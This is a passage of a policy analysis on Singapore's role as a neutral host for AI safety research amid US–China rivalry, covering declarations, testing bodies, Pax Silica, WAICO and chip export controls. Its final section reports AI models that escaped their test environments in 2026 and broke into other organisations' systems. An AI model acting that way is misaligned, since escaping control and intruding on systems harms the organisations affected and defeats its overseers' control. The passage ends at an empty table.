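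Singapore has also avoided presenting its proposals as aimed at the US or China. Wong welcomed the US government's decision to appoint a task force on AI risks, but added that national rules would not be enough. In November he called for closer AI cooperation with China at the ASEAN summit in Manila (Shah, 2026, *AI can unlock opportunities for ASEAN and China*). Singapore did not sign the Paris Declaration, in which no Chinese company or official took part. Its reasons are not public, but staying out probably made it easier to keep Chinese participants at its own meetings.

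The risk also depends on what Singapore proposes. A common form for reporting incidents would favour neither the United States nor China, and either could use it without joining anything. An inspectorate with powers over frontier developers would affect American and Chinese companies most, and campaigning for one would make it harder for Singapore to invite those companies to a meeting as a neutral host. Singapore could reduce the conflict by having its foreign ministry run the treaty campaign and leaving the research exchange to scientists. But IMDA staff help draft the Consensus, so foreign governments may see little separation between the two.

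## How far the United States has withdrawn, and from what

The United States has withdrawn from only part of the international work on AI safety, though the objection that Washington will not join assumes a broader withdrawal. It has openly refused to sign declarations and opposed UN bodies. But it still tests AI models, and in 2026 it began asking companies to show it powerful models before release. Its record on expert meetings is mixed. American officials belong to an international network of government testers, but neither of Singapore's two reports names a US federal official as a contributor.

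### The refusal in Paris

On 11 February 2025, an AI summit in Paris produced a declaration calling for open, inclusive and ethical AI. The United States did not sign it. China, France, India and the EU did, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). That article puts the number of signatory countries at 58, while the Associated Press (2025) puts it at more than 60. Fifteen months earlier, the United States and China had both endorsed the Bletchley summit's declaration.

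Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "excessive regulation" could cripple a growing industry. According to the transcript in The Spectator's *Read*, he also said "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety".

The declaration itself probably had little value. Euronews reported that experts had called it "devoid of any meaning", and that the countries that refused to sign gave this as their reason, rather than opposition to AI safety. That excuse is more plausible from Britain, which also refused, than from the United States after Vance's speech.

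Britain also refused to sign the Paris declaration, but *The Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) lists three people from the British AI safety institute among the contributors to the first exchange, about ten weeks later. A government's refusal to sign a declaration is therefore a poor guide to whether its specialists will attend a technical meeting.

### The United Nations and global rules

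Washington's opposition to UN work on AI hardened over about six months. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on how to govern it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. In February 2026, 117 countries voted to appoint the panel's 40 members. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The UN record of the meeting adds that Uruguay, speaking for a large group of developing countries and China, regretted that a vote had been held. Newsday reported that the United States had objected strongly, while its European allies voted for the panel.

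The panel assesses research and cannot make rules, so it resembles the Singapore exchange more than a regulator. The American vote therefore suggests Washington may object to scientific work on AI when the UN sponsors it, even if no regulation follows. Singapore's exchange has avoided this problem by staying outside the UN. If Singapore placed it under a UN convention or agency, American officials would have a new reason to stay away.

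President Trump said in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes his next remark as "we oppose any form of globalist regulation". IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relied on White House press pool reports, has "robust regulation" in place of "globalist regulation".

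A president who opposes "globalist" regulation could still accept strict rules at home or a deal with Beijing, while one who opposes "robust" regulation would seem to reject strict rules of any kind. Castillo and Kurtenbach also reported the word "globalist", which fits better with what the administration has done at home. IANS notes that in his remarks the president named no new order, bill or rule that he planned to withdraw.

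Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation with Xi's call to keep the technology under human control. Still, Michelle Ng reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) that the two men were getting on well at their third meeting of the year.

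Trump's objection to global rules applies to Singapore's treaty and Wong's proposed watchdog, but not to the research exchange, which sets no rules. It may not apply to the incident-reporting pilot either, because the pilot is voluntary.

### From safety institute to standards centre

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the centre to write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry develop voluntary standards, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

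The centre's work appears to have changed less than its name. Testing whether a model can help someone break into a bank is the same work whether the agency calls it safety or security. Britain also replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name in early 2025 and kept sending staff to Singapore. The US centre has also continued to test models. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and reported that they performed worse than leading American models and were easier for attackers to hijack.

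The larger change is in whom the work is meant to serve. NIST writes that the centre takes part in international work to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it will continue to advocate for American interests. This does not bar a CAISI scientist from going to Singapore, but the scientist would have to explain to a superior how drafting research priorities with colleagues from Tsinghua University counters authoritarian influence, which would not be necessary for a meeting of allies.

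### The network that dropped "safety" from its name

The United States has stayed in the main international body for government testers of AI. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The American institute founded it and was its first chair. China has never been a member.

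In December 2025 CAISI hosted the members in San Diego, where they confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to a sharper focus on the science of measurement. It does not say that Washington asked for the new name, though one without "safety" was clearly easier for the Trump administration to support.

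The United States no longer leads the network but still influences what it publishes. In February 2026 the network published a list of practices its members had agreed on for automated testing, in which a computer gives a model a set of tasks and scores the answers. NIST says the agreement reflects much of CAISI's work, including a draft guide the centre had just released for comment.

The network met again in 2026 in Seoul, alongside a large machine learning conference, and completed its first full guide for outside organisations that test AI. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that the guide builds most notably on NIST AI 800-2, an American document. The guide explains how testers should:

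- decide what a test is for and choose suitable tasks;
- keep settings and scoring consistent, so that others can compare the results;
- get the best performance out of a model;
- keep logs and find faults in the test itself.

Singapore's institute wrote an accompanying essay on testing a whole AI system rather than only the model inside it. The members plan to work next on AI agents, which are also the subject of the companion to the 2026 Singapore report.

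American and Singaporean officials can already work together on testing without the Singapore exchange. The exchange adds Chinese participants. The American government has stayed in the group that China does not belong to, but it has never had a named official at the exchange, which includes both Americans and Chinese. This could be deliberate, or it might reflect budgets or who was invited.

### Testing American models before release

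At home, the US government became more involved in testing during 2026. A June executive order set up a voluntary review of up to 30 days, in which national security agencies can examine companies' most capable models for cyberattack risks. The order asks for this preview before public release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the government has no power under the order to approve or block a launch.

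The White House finished the testing framework in early August, a few weeks after AI agents had escaped their developers' control and broken into several companies' systems. The framework covers the hacking abilities of advanced American models, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not published it by 10 September.

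The review may not be entirely voluntary. A German Marshall Fund commentary calls it "strident, if nominally 'voluntary'", and a company that wants government contracts may not feel free to refuse, though refusing breaks no law. According to the same commentary, Trump rejected calls to slow the development of the most capable models and described his own leadership and regulatory authority as enough protection against the dangers. He seems willing to have the government review dangerous models as long as no one else requires it to.

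The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which suggests ways to strengthen the order, warns against accepting AI's high-stakes results on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". That problem is worse for foreigners because, as long as the framework is secret, a tester in Singapore or Tokyo cannot tell whether an American model passed a hard test or an easy one.

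This is still safety work by most definitions. Bengio and colleagues list tougher tests of AI's offensive cyber abilities among the priorities in the 2026 report, and Washington is now arranging such tests. But the American work concentrates on threats to national security, whereas the Singapore report also covers harm to children, mental health and the possibility that people lose control of advanced systems.

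### Who contributed to the Singapore reports

The contributor lists show what happened to American participation over the same period. The counts below include everyone the two reports name, with each person counted once. Each person is assigned to the home country of their first-listed employer, not their nationality. Google DeepMind counts as American because Google owns it, although its headquarters are in London. A few small organisations are hard to place, so a difference of one or two is not meaningful.

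| Home of employer | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 44 | 34 |
| Singapore | 21 | 32 |
| China | 15 | 22 |
| Elsewhere, or international | 33 | 32 |
| Total | 113 | 120 |

The American share fell from 39% to 28%. Only about one percentage point of the fall comes from how the lists were compiled. The 2026 report also names its secretariat, which added three Singaporean officials and one person each from a Chinese and an American organisation. Without them, the American share would be 29%.

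| Type of employer | US, 2025 | US, 2026 | China, 2025 | China, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 13 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Universities and research institutes | 11 | 4 | 13 | 11 |
| Non-profits, think tanks and industry bodies | 19 | 20 | 2 | 4 |
| National government bodies | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| City government | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the decline in American names was at universities, and politics does not seem to be the main reason. MIT alone had six people on the 2025 list and none in 2026. Two of the six, Max Tegmark and Stephen Casper, were listed again in 2026 under other affiliations. The rest were mostly junior researchers, whom an organiser might invite one year and not the next.

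The figures for companies deserve more attention. Six large American developers had 11 people on the 2025 list, and five of them had six people on the 2026 list:

| Developer | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 4 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1 |
| Microsoft | 2 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 2 |
| Meta | 1 | 1 |
| xAI | 1 | 0 |

Only xAI disappeared, and its one contributor, Dan Hendrycks, returned as a representative of the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit he runs. For most purposes one person from OpenAI is as useful as two, since one is enough to tell colleagues what the Chinese participants said. The drop would be more worrying if it continued at a third exchange.

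The Chinese side changed more. The 2025 report named nobody from a Chinese company, while the 2026 report names people from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei and RealAI, and two from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research academy under the industry ministry. The Chinese government may have been involved in the first meeting too, because several of the universities and laboratories that sent people depend on state money. But by 2026, as the American government kept its distance, the Chinese participants included the kind of people who build products and write standards.

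### Whether American officials were there

The only American public employee named in 2025 worked for New York City's technology office. Nobody on either list worked for CAISI, its predecessor or any other federal agency, so no federal official publicly took part in writing the reports. Federal officials could still have attended, because the lists cover only people who contributed to the reports, and someone in a sensitive job might have asked the organisers to leave their name out.

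The American institute was missing from the list of contributors in April 2025, when it still had its old name, so the renaming cannot explain its absence. Singapore held its first exchange three months into Trump's second term, so there is no earlier meeting to compare with. A different administration might have sent people, though nobody can know for sure. The institute had launched the international network only five months before the exchange, which suggests some interest in this kind of meeting.

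The United States was one of four members of the ten-member network with no named officials on the 2026 list, along with Australia, Canada and Kenya. Britain, Japan, South Korea and the EU had staff from their institutes or AI offices, France had someone from Inria, its national computing research institute, and Singapore had many officials. Canada's absence does not suggest hostility, especially as Yoshua Bengio and several others on the list came from Canadian organisations. Britain went from three people to one. Absence from the list is weak evidence of a policy, although in the American case it fits with much other evidence of withdrawal.

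At least one of the Americans who came, Elham Tabassi, knows the government's testing from the inside. She was chief technology officer of the US AI Safety Institute, and the 2026 report lists her affiliation as the Brookings Institution. A former official can explain how officials at her old agency think and may still have contacts there, but she cannot speak for the agency or carry out its decisions.

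The drafters received American government documents, such as NIST's work in 2025 and CAISI's suggestions on agents in 2026, without American officials taking part. Singapore can keep using such documents as long as the Americans publish them, so the exchange lost more when the testing framework went unpublished than when the United States did not sign the declaration in Paris.

### Which withdrawal affects the exchange

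The exchange loses most from the absence of officials, because the two governments can use it to sound each other out only if both send someone. In 2026 a researcher from CAICT could brief a ministry afterward, but the American government could have heard about the meeting only from someone at a company or a think tank.

The change in America's own safety work has a slower effect. As testing moves to national security agencies, the Americans who know most about dangerous capabilities will hold security clearances and be unable to discuss their results with foreigners. Company staff who take part in the government's reviews may face similar limits. They could still talk in Singapore about how to monitor an AI agent, but perhaps not about what last month's hacking tests found. That would push the exchange towards the safer topics that Bucknall and colleagues already recommend, but would leave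 out some of the most urgent ones.

The withdrawal would be more serious if Washington discouraged American companies and universities from attending. It could do this without a ban, for example by counting contact with Chinese laboratories against companies that want to sell to the government. The 34 people from American employers in 2026 were more than a quarter of all contributors, and without them the meeting would have nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Meta. A Chinese engineer who wanted to know how the most capable models behave would then have much less reason to attend.

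## Whether Singapore can stay acceptable to both Washington and Beijing

Singapore belongs to an American-led coalition on AI supply chains and has an invitation to join a Chinese-led AI organisation. If either government began to see Singapore as the other's partner, researchers from its country might stop attending the exchange. Researchers from both countries attended in May 2026, but the pressure on Singapore has grown since then. China and 28 other countries founded the Chinese-led organisation in July, American officials drafted a letter in August telling countries to choose between the two groups, and in November the United States put new controls on chip exports to Singapore. The attendance in May is therefore weak evidence that both sides would come again.

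### The organisation China founded

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. At the 2026 conference, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the founding members, and China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) adds Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon. Of the members named in these reports, only China has companies that build models close to the best available.

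Under the agreement, WAICO will be an independent organisation of governments based in Shanghai. It is meant to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI and to make the technology "beneficial, safe and fair". Members also commit to the purposes of the UN Charter and to extensive consultation. These aims are broad enough to cover almost any activity, and Xinhua's summary mentions no binding standards, inspections or penalties.

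China has been more specific about what it will offer poorer countries. At the conference, Xi Jinping pledged 5,000 places on AI training courses for developing countries over five years. He called WAICO an answer to the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). A ministry in Laos or Cameroon with few AI specialists may care more about these courses than about research on losing control of advanced AI systems.

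The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing of WAICO, although it is not part of the United Nations. He called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi had proposed in 2023, and said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI. His presence gave WAICO more standing than a purely Chinese project would have had.

By late 2026 WAICO had a founding agreement, members and an official seat. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) calls the agreement a treaty, which governments normally have to ratify before it takes effect. China was still inviting countries to join.

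A delegate to WAICO will speak for a government and may have to clear statements with a ministry first, whereas a researcher at Singapore's expert meeting can say that a safety technique doesn't work without contradicting any country's official position. But WAICO can employ permanent staff and keep working between meetings, while Singapore has to gather its participants again each time. The largest difference is that WAICO is unlikely to attract Americans, at least while the US government opposes it, so it is a poor substitute for Singapore for a scientist in Beijing who wants to talk to someone from OpenAI.

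### Singapore's answer to the invitation

Two members of parliament asked the government about WAICO and Pax Silica, the American-led coalition. Josephine Teo, the digital minister, replied on 9 September 2026 that Singapore had received an invitation to WAICO and that ASEAN had no position on either group. She said Singapore would therefore consider the invitation "alongside our broader engagements with China" and other international AI initiatives (Ministry of Digital Development and Information [MDDI], 2026).

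Teo did not say when Singapore would decide or which way it was leaning. She said the decision would depend on a group's objectives, its members' shared interests, its fit with Singapore's existing commitments, and Singapore's overall interests. A government could use those criteria to justify either answer. She also resisted the comparison implied in the question, saying that the overall relationship with each partner mattered more than membership of any one group. Singapore has a regular Cyber Dialogue with the United States and a Digital Policy Dialogue with China, and Teo sits with American and Chinese members on an AI commission started by the International Telecommunication Union.

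Her remark about ASEAN put off the question, but it also reflected a real division within the bloc. ASEAN members Indonesia and Laos had already signed the WAICO agreement. Asia Society (2026) reports that Singapore and the Philippines were the only Southeast Asian countries in Pax Silica as of June 2026. As ASEAN chair in 2027, Singapore will have to find language on AI that Jakarta, Vientiane and Manila can all accept. That would be harder if Singapore were the first country in the region to belong to both WAICO and Pax Silica, or the first to turn China down publicly.

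Waiting also helps protect the research exchange. If Singapore joined, American officials who already stay away would have another reason to do so. If it refused, Chinese officials might ask why their researchers should help a country that had snubbed China's organisation. But if Singapore leaves the invitation unanswered for long enough, that starts to look like a refusal, so it can't delay indefinitely.

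### Whether WAICO competes for the same researchers

Five of the 14 members of the 2026 exchange's steering committee came from organisations in China. They worked on it in the months before China founded WAICO, when preparations must have been well advanced. The Consensus and the WAICO agreement both came out in July. The number of Chinese contributors rose, although this was a natural time for Beijing to hold its researchers back if it had wanted them to save their effort for WAICO in Shanghai.

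Researchers can also take part in both the Shanghai conference and Singapore's exchange. Concordia AI has organised safety forums at the former and helped run the latter. The International Dialogues on AI Safety brought together senior scientists from China and the West in Shanghai in July 2025, three months after Singapore's first exchange. Chinese AI safety researchers have had several places to meet foreigners for some time, and Singapore has not needed to be the only one.

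The competition could still come later, because the 2026 committee began its work before WAICO had a founding agreement. China has a limited number of people who know the technical field well and can draft in English. If WAICO sets up expert groups, the government may ask the same people to staff them. CAICT, the industry ministry's research academy, would probably be affected first, since university professors have more freedom to choose.

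Chinese participation might weaken before attendance falls. Chinese institutions could keep sending people to Singapore but send junior staff, with nobody senior on the steering committee. The exchange would look as international as before, but the Chinese participants would have less influence when they got home.

### What Singapore signed in Pax Silica

Pax Silica is meant to make AI supply chains less vulnerable, from minerals and energy to semiconductors and data centres. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), by the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, describes a programme of joint investment and trusted production that would reduce dependence on risky suppliers. AI safety, in the sense used at Singapore's exchange, is not one of its main subjects.

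Seven countries signed the first Pax Silica declaration in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Israel and Singapore. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined next, according to the Hudson Institute (2026), a think tank that hosted the American official in charge, Jacob Helberg. India joined in February 2026 and the Philippines in April. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced the EU's signing in June. By August there were 25 signatories.

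Singapore is a founding member of Pax Silica, and at the start it was the only one from Southeast Asia. The signatories want to build trusted networks, including fibre-optic cables and data centres (Ng, 2025). Writing in Fortune, Ang (2025) called the group Washington's new AI "inner circle". Singapore's government describes its role more modestly. It sent a senior civil servant, Chng Kai Fong, to the first summit and stressed two days later that the declaration was non-binding (MDDI, 2025). In January, an opposition MP asked what Singapore had contributed, which companies were involved and what the targets were. The ministry's reply did not name any contribution, company or target (MDDI, 2026).

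Singapore went further on 15 November 2026, when it signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States and eight other members of the coalition: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Britain (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) sets the agreement in the context of competition with China.

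The ten countries agreed to set up five working groups on technology and supply chains and to protect sensitive technologies from illicit transfer. They did not agree to any tariffs, trade bans or treaty obligations, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Each government will have to decide later on any practical measures.

The signatories count "knowledge" as a sensitive technology, alongside software, materials and production processes, if its improper transfer could create economic, military or intelligence risks. This could eventually affect the exchange in Singapore, where scientists come to share knowledge. Nobody has suggested that a list of research priorities falls under the definition, and published work is an unlikely target. But if a working group wanted to protect methods for testing dangerous capabilities, Singapore could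 become uneasy about hosting a detailed discussion of them.

| | WAICO | Pax Silica | Singapore's exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading country | China | United States | Singapore |
| Participants | Governments | Governments | Individual researchers, company staff and officials |
| Main subject | AI development and governance | Supply chains for AI | Priorities for safety research |
| Basis | Agreement to found an organisation | Non-binding declarations | Reports that nobody signs |
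| Singapore's position | Invited, undecided | Founding signatory | Host |

Beijing has so far directed its anger at Washington. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, accuses the United States and its partners of "building an exclusive small circle". It predicts that shutting China out will raise costs and deprive the members' companies of a market. It mentions "nine Pax Silica participants" but does not name Singapore or any other partner. China had also invited Singapore to WAICO after Singapore became a founding member of Pax Silica, so Beijing evidently did not consider that membership disqualifying.

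### The demand to choose

Washington's attitude to overlapping membership appears to have hardened in the summer of 2026. In June, Helberg said that Pax Silica "remains very flexible" and should be a "two-way street" between the United States and the other members (IANS's *AI security* (2026)). In August, Reuters obtained a draft letter from his department to the 35 countries that had signed a separate American statement on AI opportunity. Stanciuc's *Pax Silica* (2026) reports that the draft warned these countries they could not also join China's framework.

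Kazakhstan's decision to join both groups raised the question of whether a country could keep up relations with both, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race* (2026). An American official argued that a government could not remain a credible partner in one group while also taking part in its rival.

The Chinese government answered that making countries choose would hold back progress and serve nobody. Qi and Yin (2026), in *US AI take-sides push risks tech split*, a report in the state-run Global Times, called the American approach a futile gamble and contrasted it with China's openness. Beijing has little to lose from this position, since it gains whenever a member of the American coalition also joins WAICO. Chinese openness has limits too. ChinaTechNews reports that Beijing was considering restricting foreign access to Chinese models.

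If Washington applied the policy in the draft to Singapore, Singapore could lose its place in Pax Silica by joining WAICO. Teo gave her careful answer to parliament less than four weeks after the letter leaked. But the draft concerned governments that join China's framework. Letting Chinese scientists attend a conference does not amount to joining it, so Singapore could fully comply with the American demand and still hold the exchange.

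Singapore can be a neutral venue without being unaligned, as long as each side expects fair treatment at the meeting itself. American forces were already using its bases when Xi Jinping met Taiwan's president there in 2015. Membership in an AI coalition becomes a problem only if one side starts to think the other controls the meeting's invitations, agenda or security.

### The American rule on chips

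The most capable AI models need thousands of advanced chips, many of them made by the American company Nvidia. The United States restricts sales of these chips to China, but a Chinese company may be able to use them over the internet by renting computing power from a data centre in another country. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a reminder that chips for the foreign offices of companies headquartered in China have required a licence since 2023 (Quartz (2026)). A non-Chinese data centre might still be able to buy the chips and rent them to Chinese customers.

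On 16 November the US government announced new controls aimed at access through overseas data centres. Exporters will need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. The Commerce Department said these countries "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*).

The announcement came one day after Singapore had promised in San Francisco to help protect sensitive technology. Although Singapore belongs to the American coalition, it received the same treatment as Indonesia and Brazil, which are founding members of WAICO, so the list does not divide countries by which of the two groups they joined. The list shows that Washington does not fully trust Singapore with chips, but it also makes it harder for Beijing to dismiss Singapore as an American proxy.

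Prime Minister Lawrence Wong responded that the figures make Singapore look like a larger user of chips than it is. In 2025 Nvidia attributed 22% of its global chip revenue to Singapore, but only 1% of the chips were used there. He said the vast majority never enter the country. A company might order servers through its Singapore office, pay for them there and have them shipped straight from a factory to a data centre in another country.

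This explanation accounts for the statistics but removes only part of the suspicion. If the chips never reach Singapore, its customs officers can't inspect them, and Wong has acknowledged that the government lacks full information on where they end up. Such an arrangement might help someone hide a sale to China.

Wong thought Singapore could manage a fall in this trade. He worried more about the chips that companies and data centres in Singapore actually use (Yeo, 2026, *Singapore can manage impact of US chip curbs on transhipments*). Relations with Washington were strained over chips but had not broken down. On 17 November, Teo met Jeffrey Kessler, the American official responsible for export controls, and they agreed to work on practical arrangements for keeping "trusted access" to American technology. Wong had recently sat next to Trump at a dinner for ASEAN leaders and described a good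 conversation.

### Letting American inspectors in

Wong offered to facilitate American checks on how companies in Singapore use advanced chips if Washington raised concerns. He said Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but will act against companies that use Singapore to evade those controls or that break its own laws.

Singapore had done this once before, in February 2025, when its police and customs service began investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre business that had bought Nvidia chips. That June, officials from the US Bureau of Industry and Security visited Megaspeed to check its goods and documents. The case was still unresolved 17 months later, when the United States moved to put Megaspeed and six related companies on its Entity List, which restricts the supply of American technology to listed firms. Two of the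 six were also in Singapore.

American authorities also suspect a former Megaspeed executive of having worked for Chinese intelligence. Beijing denies the spying allegations. Singapore's police investigated her over possible false declarations, not espionage. They gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning because she had knowingly given them inaccurate information.

Speaking in Canberra the day after the blacklisting, Wong said he did not want Singapore to be "used and abused as a conduit". He was working with Washington on a mechanism "where America can do its own enforcement" (Wong Pei Ting, *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*, 2026). Asked whether the Americans had helped enough with Singapore's own inquiry, he replied, "We did ask for some information. Not all of it was forthcoming." A week earlier, Teo had said the two governments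 would keep communicating about Megaspeed and a related inquiry involving the server maker Supermicro (AsiaOne, *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls*, 2026).

American officials are likely to welcome this cooperation, but Chinese officials might not. An inspector who checks who is using a data centre's chips may learn a good deal about its Chinese customers, some of which could be companies that send staff to the exchange. Singapore can reply that the checks concern American goods sold on American conditions, and that it would be just as unwilling to let a company use its territory to evade Chinese law. That reply would be more convincing if Singapore published the rules for these inspections, including what inspectors may copy and whether the customers are told.

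In a Straits Times opinion article, *Singapore did its part in this Nvidia chips controversy* (2026), Chee Wee Kiong argues that Singapore took the allegations seriously and acted where it had evidence. He also notes that countries between the two powers have come under growing scrutiny. Two months before the new rule, *How Singapore can become the 'Switzerland of chips'* (Sergi and Chen, 2026) proposed that Singapore serve as a neutral place where chips, capital, talent and data come together. Singapore accounts for about 10% of the world's semiconductor output and 20% of its production of chip-making equipment.

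But Singapore has much less control over its neutrality in chips than in meetings. Washington can attach conditions to an American-designed chip wherever it goes, and Singapore has to accept them or do without. Singapore can host meetings without American permission. Participants can agree on priorities without a shared computing cluster, but if they wanted to run experiments together, the chip rules would affect the exchange more directly, because a cluster in Singapore that served both American and Chinese teams would attract the same questions that Megaspeed has had to answer.

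### The accusation against Alibaba

On 8 September, the US accused six Chinese companies of distillation, or training on American models' output. The accusation bears more directly on the exchange than the chip rules do, because one of the six, Alibaba, had staff among the 2026 contributors. Lim and Kok also name DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The accusers, who included the National Security Agency, the American electronic spying service, thought the campaigns had probably taken place with "Chinese government awareness". China rejects the whole charge.

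DeepSeek and Moonshot had nobody on the list of contributors. The agencies accused Alibaba as a company, not the people who went to Singapore. Still, a lawyer at OpenAI or Anthropic might now want to know who else will attend. Some subjects would be especially awkward to discuss. Engineers who explain how they detect abuse of a model could help a suspected copier avoid detection, and a discussion of how models reason might help someone imitate them.

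Dropping Alibaba from the next exchange to reassure the Americans would be a serious mistake for a host that wants to be neutral. It would amount to accepting one government's accusation against a company without hearing its side, and other Chinese organisations would notice. Keeping the most sensitive subjects off the agenda would be safer. The 2026 text already omits the 2025 paragraph on resisting distillation, whatever the reason.

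The two governments have kept talking. Twelve days after the accusation, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and announced that their AI dialogue was under way. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that later rounds could cover distillation. Chen did not think the prospects for cooperation were bright, but he expected some room for it on issues of common interest.

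The dispute may be harder on companies, which have commercial secrets to lose. In an essay published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slowing down to improve safety and also called a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger to the world. A company that holds both views can consistently send researchers to Singapore, because safety work that prevents an accident in China protects Americans too. But its concern about a Chinese lead also gives it reason to limit what those researchers say.

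### Open to both, and wary of a "G3"

Wong visited China in the same fortnight as the chip dispute. He met Xi in Shenzhen on 20 November and premier Li Qiang in Beijing the next day, less than a week after Singapore had signed the San Francisco Declaration. According to Yew, Wong and Li discussed international coordination on AI safety and cooperation during Singapore's year as ASEAN chair, and welcomed IMDA and CAICT's comparison of the two countries' AI frameworks. If the declaration annoyed Beijing, it did not disrupt the visit.

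Speaking to reporters on 21 November, Wong accepted that some split between American and Chinese technology may be inevitable in sensitive, high-end areas, but he hoped countries would stay free to use both elsewhere. Driverless taxis fall outside those sensitive areas, but safety research on the most capable models comes much closer to them, because the people who know most about those models work with the technology each government most wants to protect.

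His warning against a "G3" followed a three-way summit of the American, Chinese and Russian leaders. He said the world was too complex for such an order and that Singapore would keep building bridges through ASEAN. This suggests that Singapore's meeting is at risk even if Singapore avoids taking sides. The great powers may become hostile enough to stop their people from travelling to Singapore, or friendly enough to settle matters among themselves, in which case they may not need it. The meeting has most to offer when its guests mistrust each other but still want to talk, and Singapore has little influence over how long that lasts.

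### What would show that neutrality had failed

Visa refusals would be one sign of trouble, but they are unlikely in Singapore because Chinese and American citizens can both make short visits without a visa. This gives Singapore an advantage over holding the meeting in China or the United States. Participants are more likely to be blocked by their own governments. A Chinese state institute may need approval before it sends someone abroad, and an American government scientist must have it. An official who wants to keep a researcher away can leave the request unanswered.

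A boycott would be more visible, but neither side boycotted the first two exchanges. People from American and Chinese organisations helped write both reports. No US federal officials appear on either list of contributors, which is the closest thing to a boycott so far. But they were already absent in 2025, before Pax Silica existed and before the dispute over Megaspeed became public, so their absence can't be a response to either. A government that wanted to show disapproval would probably withdraw people who had taken part before. From China, the clearest signal would be CAICT's departure.

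A legal bar on attendance would do the most damage, because even willing participants would have to stay away. The US chip rule requires licences for hardware and does not restrict who may attend a meeting. Being on the Entity List does not keep a company out either. The United States put Huawei on it in 2019, and Huawei staff still contributed to the 2026 Consensus alongside people from American companies.

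Huawei's experience also shows how export rules can unintentionally disrupt scientific work. Soon after the 2019 listing, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, an international professional body based in the United States, stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers for its journals because it feared breaking the law. Chinese scientists protested, and the institute lifted the restriction within days, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules. Singapore could guard against a similar disruption by asking Washington to confirm in writing, before the next exchange, which discussions need no licence. Otherwise, a cautious company might keep its staff at home on a lawyer's advice, and the organisers would not know why they had declined.

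## Which channels governments used when AI incidents came in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI models from several companies escaped the limits of their tests, and some broke into other organisations' systems. The American and Chinese governments discussed the subject in direct talks, which they had agreed in May to hold, before most of the incidents happened. They met in each other's countries, and trade officials led the work. Their official summaries do not mention Singapore. This is only weak evidence against the idea that rivals turn to a neutral venue when something goes wrong, because none of the incidents set the two governments against each other.

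### Models that escaped their tests

In July, a group of OpenAI's models escaped their training environment and got into systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, according to the German Marshall Fund. Lim and Kok count 700 agents. Anthropic later found that its models had compromised three other organisations that month. Google's Gemini and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, then turned out to have acted outside the limits of their tests too.

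| Developer | What its models did | Public account from |
|---|---|---|
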